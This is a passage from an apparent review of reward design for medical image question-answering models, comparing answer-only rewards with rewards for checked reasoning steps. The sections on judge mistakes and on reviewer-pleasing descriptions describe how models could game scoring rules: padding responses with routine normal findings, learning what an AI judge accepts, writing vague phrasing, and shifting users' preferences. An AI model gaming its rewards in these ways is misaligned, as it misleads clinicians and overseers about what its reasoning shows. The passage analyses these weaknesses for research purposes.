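To find out whether checking steps is worthwhile, researchers need to train the same model on the same questions with and without the extra reward, then measure accuracy and grounding. *Beyond Final Answers* (Duan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. Its model, HERMES, answers questions about immune cells and dividing cells in colorectal tumors. It receives two images of the same piece of tissue, one with a standard stain that shows the structure and one with fluorescent markers that pick out particular kinds of cell.

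Software had already located and classified every cell, so a program could check the model's reasoning without an expert or a model judge. Before each answer, HERMES states four quantities, such as the number of immune cells in the connective tissue and the share of the image that the tissue covers. Each earns

max(0, 1 − |stated value − true value|/tolerance).

The tolerance for a share of the area is 30 percentage points, so a model that states 29% when the true share is 35% earns 0.8. Half the average score over the four quantities is added to the rewards for the format and the answer.

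HERMES reached 78.8% accuracy after supervised training. GRPO with only the format and answer rewards raised this to 80.0%, and adding the reward for quantities raised it to 84.5%. The quantity reward also made more of the quantities the model stated correct, though a third were still wrong after training.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether these statements depended on the image and whether the answers depended on the statements. When they removed immune cells from the fluorescent image, the model reported fewer. In all 885 questions, editing a decisive quantity in the reasoning changed the answer as the edit implied. These results are stronger evidence of both dependencies than a correct rationale alone.

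However, the main test set came from only five patients, and counting cells is easier to score than judging whether a membrane looks thickened. Both models also trained on the same questions, but the extra reward used four more true values per question. Those values cost almost nothing here, but where experts have to supply them, a fair comparison would spend the same money on extra training questions for the answer-only model.

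None of these studies had physicians count flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers before and after training. A direct test would train one copy of a model on correct answers to image quizzes and another on checked steps. Specialists would then look for flaws in the reasoning behind each copy's correct answers, without knowing which copy produced them.

Rewards may also work better when they score individual steps of the reasoning. The bonus in the four-response example applies to the whole response, so it reinforces or discourages every sentence equally, including true sentences next to a false one. *FaithMed* (2026), which trained text-only medical models, found that scoring separate steps improved accuracy by 5 to 6 points over supervised training alone. Combining a reward for the answer with one process score for the whole response gave little or no benefit after supervised training.

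### When experts are scarce

The most practical objection to training on checked steps is that experts don't have time to label enough of them. *S-Chain* took about 2,100 hours of expert work, or roughly ten minutes per image, for one disease and one type of scan. Using reports or laboratory measurements avoids much of this work, but only where they already exist.

*MM-PRM* (2025) describes a way to check steps in mathematical reasoning without experts. A model continues many times from a given step, and researchers treat the step as reliable if the model often reaches the right answer. Applied to the sclerosis item, this method would probably rate GPT-4V's mistaken step as reliable. A model that has written "no overt calcifications" can still choose sclerosis from the thickened membrane or the years of dialysis, so most continuations could end correctly. The method finds errors that change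 the answer, so it can miss hidden flaws, which by definition did not prevent a correct one.

Models can also write the reference reasoning. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) does this for six sets of questions and rewards a model when its steps resemble the references. Average accuracy was 69%, compared with 60% after supervised training alone. The model was also rewarded for right answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward for steps contributed. That reward relies on software that compares meaning, which may rate "extensive calcifications" and "no calcifications" as similar because both are about calcium.

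*MIRL* (2026), which covers general rather than medical images, uses no reference descriptions. It rewards a description both for how strongly it depends on the image and for whether the answer is right. This should discourage descriptions that a model could have written from the question alone. But a model that consistently mistook calcium for contrast dye would also produce descriptions that depend on the image, so this kind of reward can't replace checking whether the descriptions are accurate.

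### When the judge makes mistakes

Errors in a judge do more damage in training than in testing. When researchers use a judge only to test a model, they can estimate the judge's error rate and correct the total. In training, the model produces many responses and learns from those that score highest, so it can learn to produce the errors the judge misses.

The scoring rule for ChestX-Reasoner has this kind of weakness because it rewards the share of stated findings that are correct and accepts normal findings that the report doesn't mention. A response that lists three findings, one of them false, scores 67%. Adding three routine normal findings, such as no fluid around the lungs, raises the score to 83% without correcting the error. Fan and colleagues don't report that their model learned to do this, but the rule would reward it.

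*Breaking Failure Cascades* uses GPT-5-mini as the judge during training. The judge receives the correct answer and a reference rationale, then marks each sentence as valid or invalid. A sentence is valid if it agrees with the reference or helps lead to the correct answer, and naming the correct answer counts as helping. "The absence of calcification suggests encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis" would therefore pass, even though its claim about the scan is false.

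When the answer is wrong, the method also penalizes invalid sentences, and an invalid first sentence gets about 2.7 times the penalty of an invalid last one. When the answer is right, it makes no adjustment for individual sentences, on the grounds that small errors did not prevent the model from succeeding. This is a reasonable way to improve accuracy, but flawed reasoning behind a correct answer has only a slight effect on the reward for the whole response.

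After this training, the rate of early reasoning failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. The same judge, GPT-5-mini, appears to have supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what GPT-5-mini accepts. Accuracy on five unfamiliar question sets also rose, from 26.7% to 30.7% for one base model, so the model learned more than that. A second judge or a group of physicians could show how much of the improvement in reasoning was real.

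### Descriptions written to please reviewers

A model trained on human reviewers' judgments can also learn the reviewers' weaknesses. A vague phrase such as "possible subtle thickening" is hard to mark wrong. A reviewer who has read the official explanation may also accept a textbook description of the disease more readily than an accurate account of an unusual scan.

Uesato and colleagues argue that process-based feedback reduces a related risk. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by changing what users want so that they are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, an action earns no extra reward for changing users' preferences later. This argument covers only influence over time, so a model could still write a single sentence to suit the person marking it.

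Developers can discourage vague or incomplete descriptions by including omissions in the score. HERMES gets no reward for a quantity it doesn't state. ChestX-Reasoner's reward covers only the findings the model states, so leaving out a difficult one doesn't lower the reward. On yes-or-no questions about disease, 68% of the findings the model stated were correct, but it covered only 24% of the findings in the reference reasoning.

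Textbook descriptions are often true, so they need a different check. A developer could show a model a scan and a copy with the calcium removed, and reward it for reporting calcium only if it does so for the original and not for the copy. Duan and colleagues used edited images this way for testing. Using them in training would require edits that leave no trace of the finding.

The extra reward that Zafar and colleagues used to train CORAL is a simpler version of this idea. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and another 0.5 for changing its answer when the image changes. The reward doesn't check any description, and the model gets the 0.5 whether or not the new answer is right. If the correct answer is the same for both images, the model gets a higher reward for answering incorrectly on the replacement image. Some of CORAL's gain in accuracy may come from its training data, which drew on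 three of the four question sets in the test.

### When rewarding answers could improve descriptions

Supporters of answer-only training can reply that the problem is questions a model can answer without reading the image. If the questions required reading the image, rewarding correct answers would also tend to reward correct readings, and no one would need to grade the descriptions.

The GRPO formula supports this up to a point. Let *s* be the chance of a right answer after a sound description, *f* the chance after a false one, and *p* the overall accuracy. In a large group of responses with answer-only rewards, the average advantage of sound descriptions exceeds that of false ones by

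(*s* − *f*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose half of the descriptions are accurate. If the case history reveals the diagnosis and the model is right 80% of the time with either kind of description, the difference is zero. If the image is essential and the model is right 90% of the time after an accurate description but only 30% after a false one, the difference is about 1.2. Answer-only training would favor accurate descriptions in the second case, so removing questions that models can answer without the image should help.

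The experiments give this argument mixed support. In ChestX-Reasoner, answer-only rewards raised the reasoning score once the model had learned from examples. In HERMES, they raised accuracy by only 1.2 points over supervised training, even though the model had to count cells in the images to answer. Adding the reward for stated quantities raised accuracy by another 4.5 points.

Even with a perfect set of questions, rewarding only correct answers would train only the observations that affect the answer. If the case history were removed from the sclerosis item, a model would need the scan, but it might still recognize the disease from the thickened membrane alone. It would then be right equally often whether it reported the calcium or denied it. For that part of the description, *s* equals *f*, so answer-only rewards would not correct the error. To train a model to report the calcium, a developer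 would have to reward that finding directly or ask a question whose answer depends on it.
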